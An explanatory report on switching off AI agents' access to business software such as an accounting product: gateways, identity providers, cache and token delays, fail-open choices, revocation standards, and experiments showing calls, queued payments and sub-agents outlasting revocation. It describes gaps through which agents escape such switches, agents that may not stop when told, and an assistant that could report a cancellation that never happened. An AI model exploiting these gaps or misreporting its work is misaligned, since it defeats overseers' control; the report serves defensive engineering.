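| Calls pass through the tool gateway, tokens come from the identity provider, and model traffic passes through the model gateway | Stops at its next call | Stops when its token expires, or sooner if the tool gateway also blocks it | Stops when it next needs the model |
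| Same, but it has already started a script | Script stops at its next call, if its calls pass through the gateway | Script can run until the token expires | Script continues |
| Connects straight to the product with a static key, but uses the model gateway | Continues | Continues | Stops when it next needs the model |
| Employee's own assistant, connected straight to the product with a token from the product | Continues | Probably continues | Continues |

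None of the three stops the employee's own assistant. Its calls don't pass through the company's gateways, and the accounting product issued its token. The identity provider may have signed the employee in when the assistant first connected, but the product can later renew the token without contacting the identity provider again.

A switch inside the accounting product would stop every agent in the table from using the product's agent interface, provided it covers static keys, but it would not affect their access to email or the calendar. A gateway can block access to many products, but only for callers that go through it, so the two kinds of switch complement each other.

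A company can reduce the number of agents that bypass its gateway. It can store the key for the accounting product in the gateway and give the assistant only a key for the gateway, so the assistant cannot call the product directly. Employees could still connect a different assistant to the product themselves. If the product lets administrators approve assistants one by one, as Braze does, the company could approve only the gateway.

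Static keys are harder to control. An identity provider normally can't cancel a key it had no part in issuing, so the administrator has to cancel it in the product that issued it.

Requiring every agent to use one gateway also makes the gateway a single point of failure. If it fails, all the company's agents stop, and if it misses a settings change, it may let through the agent that the finance director has just blocked.

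### Putting more connections under the identity provider

Enterprise-managed authorisation, an extension to MCP, lets a company use its identity provider to decide which of its employees' assistants may connect to which products. Anthropic's Claude was the first assistant to use it. Atlassian's central approval of assistants and Notion's command for denying a member are both part of this arrangement.

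Normally, an administrator allows a connector (Anthropic's name for a link between Claude and another product), and then each employee signs in to the product and approves access. With the extension, the administrator authorises the connector once and chooses which groups of employees get it. When the bookkeeper logs in to Claude, the identity provider issues an authorisation, Claude passes it to the product, and the connection is ready without a consent screen. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* set up 2,000 employees this way.

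The identity provider can therefore switch off connections it previously could not control. According to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, removing a person from the identity provider removes their access to the connectors at the same time. An administrator can also limit the permissions Claude may request for a particular role. If a product has separate scopes for reading and changing invoices, the finance director could let the bookkeepers' AI assistants read invoices but not change them.

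Even after removal, Anthropic says, existing sessions last until the access token expires or someone revokes it. The company's remedy is to make tokens expire sooner, which is easier here because Claude can check with the identity provider without involving the user. But with five-minute tokens, a ten-minute identity provider outage would interrupt every such connection, whereas most one-hour tokens would outlast it.

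Anthropic has a fallback for such failures, but it can defeat the switch. If an administrator leaves individual sign-in on alongside central authorisation, Claude tries the identity provider first and, if that fails, prompts the user to sign in individually. Suppose the finance director removes the bookkeeper from the group allowed to use the accounting connector. Central authorisation fails as intended, but Claude then offers an individual sign-in, and if the bookkeeper has a separate password for the product, the assistant may be connected again a minute later. An administrator can prevent this by requiring the connector to use only the identity provider, though the company's assistants will then lose access when the identity provider fails.

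The arrangement is in beta. At launch it worked with one identity provider, Okta, and seven connectors: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. None of the seven connectors is for an accounting product, though any vendor can add support. Employees can still add personal connectors, which the identity provider does not manage. If the bookkeeper has connected the assistant to a private file-storage account and copied invoices there, removing them from the identity provider won't stop the assistant from reading the copies.

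## How long a switch takes to reach every server

When someone turns agent access off, the product saves the new setting in one place, usually a database, but many servers have to enforce it. Suppose 20 servers handle agents' calls to the accounting product. The operator turns off the agent interface for all 500 tenants, and the settings page immediately shows "off". An agent's next call may still succeed if it reaches a server that has the old setting.

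The time a switch takes to reach every server depends on how the servers get the setting. Each server can read the stored setting on every request, refresh its own copy at intervals, or wait for a message announcing the change.

### Reading, copying and pushing

Reading the stored setting on every request gives the shortest delay but takes the most work. If agents make 200 calls a second, the database has to handle 200 extra reads a second, and every call has to wait for its read to finish. Agents' access also depends on the database being up.

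Each server can avoid most of these reads by caching the setting, which means keeping a copy in its own memory. Onyx, which makes an AI chat product for companies, caches its security settings on each server for up to 10 seconds and warns that a change can take that long to apply everywhere. If the accounting product did the same, its 20 servers would make 2 reads a second in total instead of 200.

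Until every server has refreshed its copy of the setting, some allow calls that others refuse. An assistant whose calls go to different servers may get a refusal, then a success, then another refusal. An administrator who tests the switch with a single call during this time could wrongly conclude that it has failed or that it has worked everywhere. It is better to wait the full 10 seconds before testing.

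Delays add up when one cache reads from another. If each server refreshes every 10 seconds from a regional copy, and the regional copy refreshes every 10 seconds from the database, a change can take up to 20 seconds to reach every server.

With pushed messages, the database sends each change to the servers when it happens. This can be very fast even in a huge network. Cloudflare (2025), which relays and protects web traffic for other companies, described a change that it deployed at 08:47 on December 5, 2025, and that had reached its whole network by 08:48. Reversing the change also took about a minute. However, a server may miss a pushed message because of a network fault and keep the old setting indefinitely. A sensible design therefore pushes changes and also has each server reread the setting every minute or so, in case a message was lost.

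A system that delivers changes quickly spreads mistakes just as quickly. Cloudflare was using a kill switch that day, and the change triggered an old programming error across its network. Cloudflare later wrote that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. By spring 2026, it was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic checks for problems.

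For agent access, a reasonable compromise would be to send "off" to every server at once and "on" in steps. A gradual "off" would let a data leak continue on the last servers to receive it. But the vendor should rehearse the switch on a quiet day, because Cloudflare's error appeared the first time anyone used the kill switch on that type of rule.

Preparing a switch can take longer than delivering it. During Google's cloud outage in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The button to disable the faulty part was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start. A vendor that builds and tests its switch in advance avoids the delay between finding the cause and starting the rollout.

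### Counting the late calls

A late call is one that a server allows after someone has turned access off. Suppose agents make r calls a second, and T is the longest time, in seconds, that a server or token can go without a check. If the checks are evenly staggered, the share of calls that still succeed falls steadily from 100% to zero over T seconds. On average, half of the calls in that period succeed:

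late calls = r × T ÷ 2

At 200 calls a second, a cache that refreshes every 10 seconds lets through an average of 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 calls after the switch is flipped. Self-contained tokens that last an hour and that no server checks against the switch let through an average of 200 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 360,000.

| How the 20 servers check | Reads of the setting per second | Longest delay | Late calls |
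| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every request | 200 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Cache, 1 second | 20 | 1 second | 100 |
| Cache, 10 seconds | 2 | 10 seconds | 1,000 |
| Cache, 60 seconds | 0.33 | 60 seconds | 6,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, never checked | 0 | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| One-hour tokens, never checked | 0 | 1 hour | 360,000 |

The one-second cache seems like a good tradeoff. It requires a tenth as many reads as checking on every request, and it allows only 100 late calls.

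These figures assume that calls arrive at a constant rate and spread evenly over the servers or tokens, that every refresh succeeds, and that agents don't slow down when some of their calls fail. They also assume that token ages are spread evenly from zero to an hour and that the authorization server stops issuing and renewing tokens at the moment of the change.

Real systems will differ. If all 20 servers refresh their caches at the same moment, agents can make from zero to 2,000 late calls, depending on when the operator makes the change. If everyone's assistant connects at 9:00 and the operator acts at 9:05, every token has 55 minutes left, and agents can make 660,000 late calls.

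In the evenly staggered case, three quarters of the late calls come in the first half of the period. An operator who notices after 30 minutes that one-hour tokens still work, and then closes the interface, prevents only the last 90,000 of the 360,000 calls.

The same formula can roughly estimate the number of late calls when revocation is slow. Braze, for example, can take a few minutes to revoke a company's tokens. If it revoked them at a steady pace over three minutes, and the company's agents made 200 calls a second, they could make about 18,000 late calls. A setting that refuses all agents doesn't have to work through a list of connections, so it should take effect sooner.

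### Policies on users' computers

A company can also restrict agents in the software on its employees' computers, for instance by listing the MCP servers agents may use. These settings can take much longer to apply.

The code editor VS Code reads such policies only when it starts, according to JFrog's *Enforce Organization-Wide MCP Policies*. After the company distributes a new list, each programmer has to quit the editor completely and reopen it, since reloading the window is not enough. Until then, the editor may still reach servers that the company has not approved, and this could go on for days if the programmer leaves it open.

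Claude Code receives changed organisation settings when it next starts or at its hourly check, according to Anthropic. If those checks are evenly staggered, the average delay for running programs would be half an hour, the same as for one-hour tokens. Anthropic adds that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change. For example, a minimum-version rule stops an outdated program from starting but doesn't end one already running.

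Such policies are still worth having because they also cover MCP servers that the company doesn't control. In an emergency, though, refusing the calls at the server or gateway is much faster.

### When the settings service is down

A server that cannot find out the current setting must still either allow the agent's call (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

Suppose the settings database is down for 20 minutes and agents make 240,000 calls in that time. Servers that fail closed refuse all of them, although in most outages nobody has switched agents off. If the servers fail open instead, they allow every call, even if the operator had switched agents off an hour earlier.

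If there are four such outages a year, and agent access is off for a total of 10 hours a year, failing closed refuses nearly 960,000 legitimate calls. Failing open allows about 1,100 forbidden calls, assuming outages and emergencies are unrelated. But they may well be related, because a runaway agent could overload the database and disable the switch meant to stop it, and an attacker could do this on purpose. One wrong payment can also do more harm than thousands of failed lookups.

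Google chose to fail open after its June 2025 outage, in which a faulty check caused its servers to refuse customers' requests. In its report, which the ticketing company Ventrata copied to its own status page, Google promises that requests will get through if such a check fails. The faulty code enforced quotas, according to an extract published by the programmer Willison (2025). If a quota check fails open, some customers use more than their share for a while, which is far less serious than an agent paying the wrong supplier.

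Cloudflare now prefers a third option it calls "fail stale", in which the server keeps using the last setting that worked. If the server can't do that, it fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare's engineers decided was better for that case. Failing stale suits agent access well because the last known setting is usually still right.

If some servers can't reach the database and keep using their last copy of the setting, an operator can save "off" while those servers still allow access. An age limit on the copy limits how long this can last. Suppose a server refuses agents' calls once its copy is more than five minutes old. Five minutes after any change, every server then either has the new setting or refuses all agents. In a 20-minute outage, agents lose about 15 minutes of work, compared with 20 if servers refused calls as soon as they lost the connection. A server that has just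 restarted has no copy, so it should refuse agents until it gets one.

The limit can differ between tools. "Look up customer" might run on an hour-old setting, while "record payment" stops after 30 seconds.

Claude Code gives its customers a similar choice. By default, it starts without waiting for fresh settings from Anthropic's servers, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a list of such controls from the security company PromptArmor. A customer can instead make the program exit if it cannot fetch fresh settings, but then nobody at the customer's company can start Claude Code while the settings service is unreachable.

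### Standards for revocation and security events

When an administrator revokes tokens, a server usually replies that the request succeeded, but under the relevant standards this reply means less than the administrator might expect.

Under the OAuth revocation standard, the authorization server invalidates the token immediately and replies with code 200. But Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some servers may receive the change later than others. They ask developers to keep this delay short but don't specify a maximum. The server also replies 200 if the token was already invalid, so a mistyped token produces the same reply as a successful revocation. If the reply is 503, the application has to assume the token still exists.

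The standard defines no way to tell other servers that a self-contained token is no longer valid. A newer specification, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), partly fills this gap with a published list where a server can look up whether a token is still valid. In early November 2026, the specification was waiting for publication as an internet standard. A server that keeps a copy of the list faces the same delay as with any other cache.

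*Global Token Revocation*, the proposal for revoking all of one user's tokens, is more explicit about what its reply means. Code 204 means that revocation has begun. Parecki notes that it may finish later, especially where the tokens are stored in several places or are self-contained. The server may send 204 even if it can't revoke access tokens at all. It can optionally send a separate notice when revocation is complete, for callers that need to know, such as security incident management tools.

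That notice uses standards for sharing security events between companies, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved in September 2025. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework, covers delivery. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, including one called "session revoked", and covers "human or robotic users". An event can identify a session directly or by a combination of user, device and tenant. The wholesaler's identity provider could use this event to make the accounting product end the bookkeeper's sessions without waiting for any token to expire.

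An event can also include when the revocation happened, separately from when the sender issued the event. In one of the profile's examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart. Those numbers are illustrative, but a receiver could compare the times in real events to measure the sender's delay.

Products from different vendors may not yet work together smoothly. The OpenID Foundation has drafted another document on interoperability, but its working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

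*Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, tells the receiver to check an event, store it and immediately reply with code 202, "accepted". The receiver should do everything else afterwards, including acting on the event, so that the sender doesn't have to wait. The events "are not commands", and a receiver may ignore any it doesn't need.

After the reply, the receiver can't count on getting the event again. The rules are similar when a receiver collects events itself instead of waiting for them. The IETF standard *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* lets the sender discard an event once the receiver has acknowledged it. If the receiver then fails to pass the event on to its gateways, nothing prompts the sender to send it again.

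### Six stages of a revocation

This gap between receiving and enforcing a revocation is the subject of a recent series of experiments. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| C0 | The issuer of the permission has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed event |
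| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and sent back a receipt |
| C5 | No revoked call has taken effect at any gateway during a set period |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. For gateways g₁ to gₙ and an observation period W, their rule amounts to:

complete = C0 ∧ C4(g₁) ∧ … ∧ C4(gₙ) ∧ C5(g₁, W) ∧ … ∧ C5(gₙ, W)

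The rule leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only that the message is on its way. It covers only a fixed list of gateways, a fixed list of calls and a finite period. If the vendor forgets the server that still supports the 2024 version of MCP, the rule can be met while agents keep working there.

Liu and colleagues prove that no monitoring system can confirm a revocation from stages C0 to C3 alone. Those stages can go identically in two different cases. In the first, every gateway gets the new setting and refuses all the calls. In the second, the link to one gateway fails after the receiver has stored the event, and a call gets through. A monitor with data only from C0 to C3 must give the same report in both cases. Reporting "complete" would be wrong in the second case, and not reporting it would leave the successful revocation in the first unconfirmed.

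The proof leaves two options. The monitor can collect evidence from the gateways and from the data that agents could have changed. Alternatively, the system can provide a stronger guarantee, for example that messages always arrive within a known time or that gateways fail closed. The five-minute age limit described above is such a guarantee, because a gateway that missed the message refuses every call once five minutes have passed.

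### A cut link on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, spread over three data centre zones. Two were receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. The other six ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, a file service, a second database, a program that made the calls and a program that caused the fault.

The test repeated the same 225 calls. Each stood in for a call that an agent had made in an earlier benchmark, but only created a harmless file or database row. Liu and colleagues counted the effects by checking the files and rows rather than relying on the gateways' responses.

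Each block of the test had three phases, and every phase began with a real logout in Keycloak, which sent a revocation event to both receivers:

- In the normal phase, all the links worked.
- In the fault phase, a network rule on receiver B dropped its messages to its four gateways. Everything else kept working, including the link from Keycloak to receiver B and the links that carried agents' calls.
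- In the recovery phase, the rule was gone.

Liu and colleagues ran 30 blocks, then built a second set of 16 machines and ran 30 more. They alternated the order of the normal and fault phases. The results for each run of 30 blocks were identical:

| Phase | Calls made | Calls that took effect | Receiver B's reply | Receipts from B's gateways, per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | 202 | 4 |
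| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | 202 | 0 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | 202, from the fault phase | 4 |

In every block of the fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect. Receiver B had acknowledged and stored the event each time, so Keycloak could reasonably count the delivery as successful.

The test shows that every confirmation up to C3 can look normal while gateways that never received the revocation message predictably keep allowing calls. The 49.78% doesn't estimate how often revocations fail, because Liu and colleagues caused the fault themselves and assigned 112 of the calls to receiver B's gateways in advance. If only two of the eight gateways had been behind the broken link, about a quarter of the calls would have taken effect. Liu and colleagues also note that the 60 identical blocks are not 60 independent observations of real systems.

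Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a single machine with other companies' software for enforcing rules and injecting faults, and again 112 of 225 calls took effect, so the result doesn't depend on one gateway program.

They also tried letting receiver B collect its events from Keycloak. Receiver B's gateway allowed calls until the receiver collected the events, and then refused all 225. This would not have recovered the events in the main test, because receiver B had already acknowledged them and Keycloak no longer held them for collection. A vendor that adds polling as a backup for pushed events therefore has to keep each event available until the gateways confirm it.

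### The same fault with a live agent

The repeated calls followed a script, whereas a real agent can change its plan after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The agent worked on ten tasks with files and databases. They ran each task twice with no revocation, twice with a normal revocation and twice with a broken link, for 60 runs in total. The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call, before the agent received the result.

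| | Normal revocation | Broken link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The 145 changes came from 16 of the 20 runs with a broken link. In the other four, the agent stopped early or changed nothing, so a missed revocation makes harm possible but not certain.

In the 17 runs where the agent tried again after a normal revocation, it made fewer than two further calls on average. That is mildly reassuring about the risk that agents will keep looking for a way around a refusal. But every call in these runs went through gateways that refused everything, so the agent had no other tool that worked. The agent was also weak, completing only 4 of the 60 runs successfully, and a stronger model might be more persistent.

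Agents go on to the next step when a call succeeds and tend to stop when one fails, so the two groups had different numbers of chances. The difference between 344 and 31 calls therefore doesn't measure how much the broken link increased the risk.

### Two predictions that failed

Liu and colleagues also reported two predictions that turned out to be wrong. One was about how many messages a more robust way to deliver revocations would need. They simulated 1,000 gateways and combined pushed messages with "repair", which lets a gateway get a missed message from other gateways or from a shared log. They compared this with gateways that only check a signed log every 10 seconds, and set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway in advance.

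| Gateways cut off from pushed messages | Method | Late calls per gateway | Messages per gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| 20% | Log checks | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| 50% | Log checks | 50.549 | 6.001 |

With half the gateways cut off, push with repair failed the test because it exceeded the message limit, although it still let through far fewer late calls. Whether the failure matters depends on the limit. An operator facing a data leak would probably accept three or four more messages per gateway to avoid 49 late calls.

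The simulation also covered other methods with 20% of gateways cut off. Checking the status on every request took 600 messages per gateway, and if gateways denied access whenever a check failed, a fifth of legitimate access was lost. Downloading a status list every 10 seconds took 750,000 bytes per gateway, compared with about 3,900 bytes for push with repair. Plain pushed events reached only 80% of the gateways.

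A 60-second cache failed for a different reason. Liu and colleagues required a record that outsiders could check, and a cache that expires leaves none. A vendor that only wants a fast switch could drop this requirement and rate the cache higher. All of these results come from simplified models of each method, not real products.

The other prediction was that a risk-based schedule would do at least 30% better than a uniform one on two measures of harm. Liu and colleagues tested this on 204 benchmark runs with 3,436 tool calls. The risk-based schedule did slightly worse on both measures, though the uncertainty on the main one was wide enough to include a benefit. Based on this experiment, a vendor has no reason to build anything more complicated than a schedule that treats all gateways equally.

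### Confirming that a switch has worked

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies their rule and tested it on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Under a simpler rule that treated stored events as success, all eight counted as complete. Under a rule that required receipts from every gateway, six did. The full monitor reported only the one that was complete. The researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so the test checks that the monitor follows its own rule but doesn't show whether it would catch every fault in a real system.

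The monitor also distinguishes between a gateway that hasn't confirmed and a call that has already got through. If a forbidden call takes effect before a late receipt arrives, the monitor still reports a violation. This helps an investigation, because someone has to find and correct what the call changed.

Such a monitor needs little time compared with the minutes a revocation can take. Storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.81 seconds, and storing the results of 10,000 calls took 10.22 seconds.

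An accounting vendor could build something simpler into its settings page. Each server would report which version of the setting it uses, and the page would show "off on 19 of 20 servers" until the last one reported the change. If a server didn't report, the operator could take it out of service.

Without such a display, an administrator can only make harmless test calls and see whether they fail. If one of 20 servers still has the old setting and each call goes to a random server, a single test call has a 5% chance of reaching that server. Twenty calls have a 64% chance, and about 90 calls have a 99% chance.

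## Requests and jobs already under way

An agent's earlier requests can still take effect after every server has the new setting, because a server checks the switch when a call arrives. Work that has passed this check may continue for seconds or, if it repeats on a schedule, for years.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant is paying 60 suppliers. At 9:05, the finance director discovers that the assistant took some of the suppliers' bank details from forged emails, and switches off agents at the wholesaler. By then the bank has made 24 payments, the product is sending one more to the bank, 20 are waiting in the product's queue, and the assistant hasn't yet requested the last 15. Refusing new calls stops those 15 but not the 21 that are queued or being sent.

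### Why accepted work carries on

The product sends the 20 queued payments itself, using its own credentials for the bank. It no longer needs the assistant's token, so revoking that token doesn't stop them. Other kinds of work can also outlast a switch:

- A running request has already passed the server's check. It may still have several steps to go, such as saving a payment and then marking the invoice as paid.
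- A scheduled task starts inside the product. If the assistant set up a payment for every Friday, no agent makes a call on Friday that the server could refuse.
- A webhook is a message that one system sends to another automatically when something happens. If the assistant requested one for each approved invoice, the product will keep sending invoice data to the address it gave.
- A sub-agent is a second agent that carries out part of the first one's task. If it has its own token, it can continue after an administrator revokes the first agent's.

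Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested what happens in several widely used systems when authorization ends while work is already under way. In one test, the researcher paused a request just after Kubernetes had allowed it, withdrew the user's permission, and confirmed that Kubernetes refused a new request. When released, the paused request still took effect in all 30 trials.

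Another test used NATS, which passes messages between programs. The researcher emptied a queue, and NATS showed no stored or pending messages. But in all 30 trials, a program that had already taken a message from the queue still published its result. Similarly, an accounting product that shows "0 payments waiting" could still have a payment in progress in the program that sends payments to the bank.

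Kafka, which stores streams of records on several servers, accepted forbidden writes in all 10 trials of the normal procedure for withdrawing permission. Waiting until every server had applied the change did not prevent such writes either, because a request that had already passed its permission check could still write its data. These counts don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researcher chose when each request paused.

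### Four ways to handle the rest of the payment run

The product can let accepted work finish, cancel it, pause it, or check permission again just before each payment goes to the bank. In every case, it refuses the 15 payments the assistant has not yet requested.

| Choice | The payment on its way to the bank | The 20 queued payments | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let it finish | Goes out | Go out | Money goes to forged accounts |
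| Cancel | May go out anyway | Product deletes them | Someone pays twice, or not at all |
| Pause | Probably goes out | Wait | Payments are out of date when they resume |
| Check again | Goes out if it has passed the last check | Product refuses them while agents are off | A route without the check stays open |

If the average payment is €2,000, letting the work finish puts another €42,000 at risk. Letting a job finish is the simplest choice when the job is harmless, such as a half-written sales report. It can also be right when stopping a running request halfway would leave the books inconsistent.

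Cancelling stops the 20 queued payments but may not stop the one already on its way, because the bank may have accepted it just before the cancellation arrived. If the product marks this payment as "cancelled", the bookkeeper may pay the supplier again by hand. The product should instead show "outcome unknown" until the bank confirms what happened. It should also keep a list of the 20 cancelled payments, because some are for genuine invoices that are due.

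A pause keeps that list automatically, but circumstances can change during the pause. The bookkeeper may pay an urgent invoice by hand at 11:00, and the product may pay it again when the queue restarts at 14:00. The agent's own software can also cause duplicates. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents and found that some can repeat a finished step when a paused run resumes.

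A unique number for each payment helps prevent duplicates if the bank refuses to process the same number twice. In Santos-Grueiro's NATS tests, delivering one request twice produced two effects in all 10 trials, and adding an identifier reduced this to one. But NATS keeps identifiers only for a set time, and after that a repeat went through. A vendor should find out how long the bank checks for repeated payment numbers before restarting a queue that has been paused for days.

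For this payment run, the best approach is probably to hold the 20 queued payments, wait for the bank's answer about the one on its way, and refuse the rest. The finance director can then compare the 20 bank accounts with earlier invoices, release the genuine payments and delete the others.

### Cancelling an MCP task is only a request

A server can handle a long tool call as a task. It immediately gives the assistant a task ID, and the assistant checks later whether the result is ready. The assistant can also ask to cancel the task, but Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* only requires the server to acknowledge the request. The server decides whether and when to stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed".

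The assistant may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking whether the job stopped. It could then tell the bookkeeper that it has cancelled the payment run while the product keeps paying suppliers. The vendor's switch should act directly on the jobs in the product's queue, and the settings page should show what happened to each one.

If a switch refuses every request from an agent, the agent can't cancel a task or check its status. The server could keep accepting cancellations while agents are off, because a cancellation can't start new work.

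Ordinary requests have no task number. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a client cancels one over the web by closing the connection where it is waiting for the response. This tells the server that the client wants to cancel, but a payment, for example, may already have reached the bank. Khan found that in agent frameworks, too, a tool can take effect after the user cancels the run or the run times out.

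An operator also cannot rely on a message telling the model to stop. Munirathinam (2026) found in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that whether a running agent obeys such a message depends on the model, so enforcement belongs outside the model.

### Checking again just before the effect

A second check helps only if the switch can't change between the check and the action. Otherwise, the product could check the switch and find agents on, the finance director could turn them off a tenth of a second later, and the product would still send the payment.

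Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, recommends checking approval and making the change in a single indivisible operation, such as one database transaction. In one set of tests with separate approval and ticket services, the approval disappeared after the agent's software had rechecked it, and the change still went through in all 15 runs. When the check was tied to the change itself, the service refused the change in all 15 runs.

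Common agent software may not check that an approval still holds before acting on it. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval, but it then runs the tool without checking again. In 23 runs where the facts behind an approval changed during the pause, LangChain still applied all 28 affected changes. An added check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

An operation that took about 50 milliseconds ran, on average, less than a millisecond longer with Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a valid approval than with a simpler program that made the same final check.

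Defining an approval too broadly can cause a larger problem. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the service refused the other 15, because each approval named the version of the record that the first change replaced. If the approvals for the 60 payments all named the current state of the wholesaler's bank account, the first payment would invalidate the other 59 approvals. Each approval should instead name one invoice, with its amount and the supplier's account number.

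The accounting product can't include the bank in its database transaction, so it can check the switch and mark the payment as "sending" in one transaction, and contact the bank only after that. Every payment is then clearly before or after the switch change. Payments marked before the change may still go out, and the product has a list of them.

When one service grants approval and another makes the change, Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use pass that covers one exact change and soon expires. The pass can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. With a ten-second pass, a payment could go out almost ten seconds after the finance director withdrew permission, or slightly later if the two services' clocks differ.

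A gateway often can't add the final check. GitHub's ordinary API has an option to accept a proposed code change only if the code is still the version that someone reviewed. Santos-Grueiro found that GitHub's MCP tool lacked this option and, in a test run, accepted a newer version. Of 20 operations with a comparable safeguard in the ordinary API, the agent tools fully preserved it in 11. In the other nine, they dropped it, weakened it or moved it to a different point. The vendor therefore has to build the check into the product or give its agent tools the same options as its API.

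### Waiting for earlier work to end

A product can also let earlier work finish and show the message "agents are off" only afterward. Santos-Grueiro built this for Kafka. Each request carries the version of the permission under which Kafka allowed it. Withdrawing permission closes that version to new requests, and the withdrawal counts as complete only when every earlier request has ended. In 10 trials, no forbidden write occurred after the confirmation.

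This reduced Kafka's throughput by 18.9% with 32 simultaneous writers and by 15.0% with 128, though the researcher didn't control what else the test machine was doing. The slowdown matters for a system that handles huge numbers of messages, but hardly for 60 payments.

Such a barrier should cover only the permission that someone is withdrawing. In one comparison, an old request kept running for at least 1.5 seconds. Unrelated work finished in the meantime in all four runs when the barrier was limited to that permission, but had to wait in all four when it covered the whole server. In the accounting product, a broad barrier could make 499 companies wait for the wholesaler's last payment.

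### A cut at the source and a barrier at every exit

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies how to stop work that has spread over several systems. In its first example, an agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Someone then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. Although all three steps succeeded, another program can still take the message from the queue and finalize the reservation. For the wholesaler, the message could be a queued payment and the reservation could be money the bank has set aside for that payment.

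Zhu and Wang's method has two main parts. The first, which they call the cut, retires the permission in a central record so that nobody can issue new credentials or delegate further work under it. The cut doesn't reach work that other systems have already accepted, so the second part is a barrier at each place where an effect can occur, which blocks anything based on the retired permission. In the example, one barrier belongs in the part of the product that sends payments to the bank.

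The barriers can't all take effect at the moment of the cut. If a payment gets through between the cut and a barrier, the system has to record that it came before the barrier. It also has to account for every message in transit between systems until the message is accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise the product could correctly report an empty queue just after sending a payment, the bank could correctly report the same just before receiving it, and the payment would still go out.

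The method gives one of three verdicts, and it considers them in this order:

1. "Not stopped" means there is evidence of live work, such as a message that is still in transit.
2. "Cannot tell" means there is no such evidence, but something is missing, such as a report from one of the systems.
3. "Stopped" means every barrier is up and all the earlier work and messages are accounted for.

The lack of a response, however long it lasts, doesn't show whether a request went through. If a bank hasn't answered a payment request after an hour, the finance director still doesn't know whether the payment went out.

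### Testing the cut and the barrier

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases, and all had the expected outcome. Seven of the runs tested a late effect. In the first three groups below, a separate program scheduled the effect before anyone tried to stop it, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway.

| What was in place | Runs | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
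| Cut, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and barrier, after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and barrier, with a program that had loaded the old state | 1 | Refused |

The comparison isolates the barrier well because the effect and its timing were otherwise the same in the first three groups. The remaining cases included some with missing barriers, which correctly led to "cannot tell". A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

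But the tests were small and artificial. The effects were harmless entries in a local file, with no network, outside provider or real payment. The tests therefore show that the rules work in a program built to follow them, but not that a real bank or MCP server could supply the necessary evidence.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a "stopped" verdict is always correct under their assumptions, which are demanding. The list of places where work can wait or take effect must be complete, no effect may bypass the barriers, and every message between systems must be traceable. If the vendor leaves the scheduler that makes the Friday payments off the list, the method could report "stopped" on Thursday and the payments would still go out on Friday.

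If an outside service can neither list its pending work nor block it, a monitor can soundly report only "cannot tell". As in Liu and colleagues' proof, its observations would be the same whether or not a payment was waiting. This result would probably be common today, since an MCP server only has to acknowledge a cancellation.

Stopping a job doesn't reverse what it has already done, even if its "stopped" status is correct. The bank has already made 24 payments, and the wholesaler has to ask for that money back separately.

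### Work that someone else has also authorised

Deleting everything the assistant handled would be too broad. Suppose the purchasing manager had independently authorised one of the 20 queued payments, with correct bank details. If the finance director withdraws only the assistant's permission, that payment should still go out.

Zhu and Wang let a payment continue on the purchasing manager's permission after the assistant's is withdrawn, but only through an explicit transfer. The system makes a new decision based on the manager's permission alone, and the amount and recipient must stay the same. Without this step, the assistant's withdrawn permission could remain in effect under the manager's name. If company rules require both approvals, losing one stops the payment. Each situation was tested once, and both tests gave the right result.

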